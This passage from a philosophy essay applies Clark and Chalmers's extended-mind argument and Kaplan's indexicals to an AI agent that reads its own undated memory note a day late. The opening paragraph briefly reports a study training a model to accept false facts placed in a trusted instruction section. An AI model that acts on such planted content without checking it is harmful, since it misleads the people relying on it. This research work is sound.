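Developers can also train a model to trust a labelled section of its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger trained the same model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact in that section. They then put new false facts there. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new ones without citing the instructions 86 per cent of the time on simple questions, up from 9 per cent before training. It was still easier to argue the model out of these beliefs than out of ones researchers had trained directly into its weights, which may be an advantage if other people can write in the file.

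Clark and Chalmers considered a further condition, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they weren't sure it was necessary. The agent's note can meet this condition if we leave consciousness aside. The agent wrote the note because it accepted what Anna told it, and the note led to its decision on Wednesday. So the later state comes from the earlier one, which wasn't true when a second data centre merely reread Anna's message.

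If the notes hold a belief, the believer has to be the whole agent, including its files. It can't be a virtual instance, because Monday's instance no longer existed by Wednesday. The two instances don't form one of Chalmers's threads either, since a thread requires the full conversation to be passed on and a two-line note passes on much less. On Tuesday, when no model was running, the agent would still believe that the bakery was closed, just as Otto keeps his beliefs while he is asleep. Anyone who denies that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs can say instead that a new believer learned about the bakery on Wednesday from a note that an earlier one had left.

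### A note read a day late

Otto's entry about the museum is as true on one day as on the next. Suppose that on Monday 9 March Anna tells the agent that she has to order the cake by Tuesday, and the agent writes, "The deadline is tomorrow." She means to come back that evening, but doesn't start another session until Tuesday. By Kaplan's rule for indexicals,

tomorrow(c) = day(c) + 1.

When the agent wrote the note, "tomorrow" referred to 10 March, but when the agent reads the note, it would refer to 11 March. If the agent accepts the sentence as written, it will tell Anna that she has another day, and Ben won't get his cake.

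All three of Clark and Chalmers's main conditions can hold here. The note was in the context, and the agent read it easily and trusted it. Yet on Tuesday the agent doesn't believe what it believed on Monday, because the file preserved the character of Monday's thought but not its content. The agent goes wrong because it trusts the note automatically, though that trust was supposed to make the notebook like a memory.

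Clark and Chalmers could appeal to their further condition, since the agent never endorsed the claim that the deadline was Wednesday. That explains why Tuesday's belief is new. To keep the old belief, the agent has to trust what the note meant when the agent wrote it, which requires knowing something about the context in which it was written.

If the file is dated, the agent can work out that the deadline is 10 March and, knowing today's date, that the deadline is today. If the file has no date, the agent can still think of the deadline as the day after it wrote the note. It would be thinking about the right day without knowing when that day is, like Jones just after midnight. It could ask Anna when they last spoke. Rip Van Winkle could fall back on his memory of the day he fell asleep, but the new session has only the note. If the agent doesn't treat the note as something written earlier,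 nothing else connects its thought with the right day.

Bozickovic might say that the agent is still thinking of 10 March and wrongly takes it to be in the future, as Rip wrongly takes the day he remembers to be yesterday. That is plausible if the agent has only repeated the note. But once it has entered "cake deadline" in Anna's calendar under 11 March and planned Tuesday around other errands, it is hard to see what would make its belief about the 10th. If it opens the undated file every morning and reads it the same way, it will take the deadline to be the next day every time.
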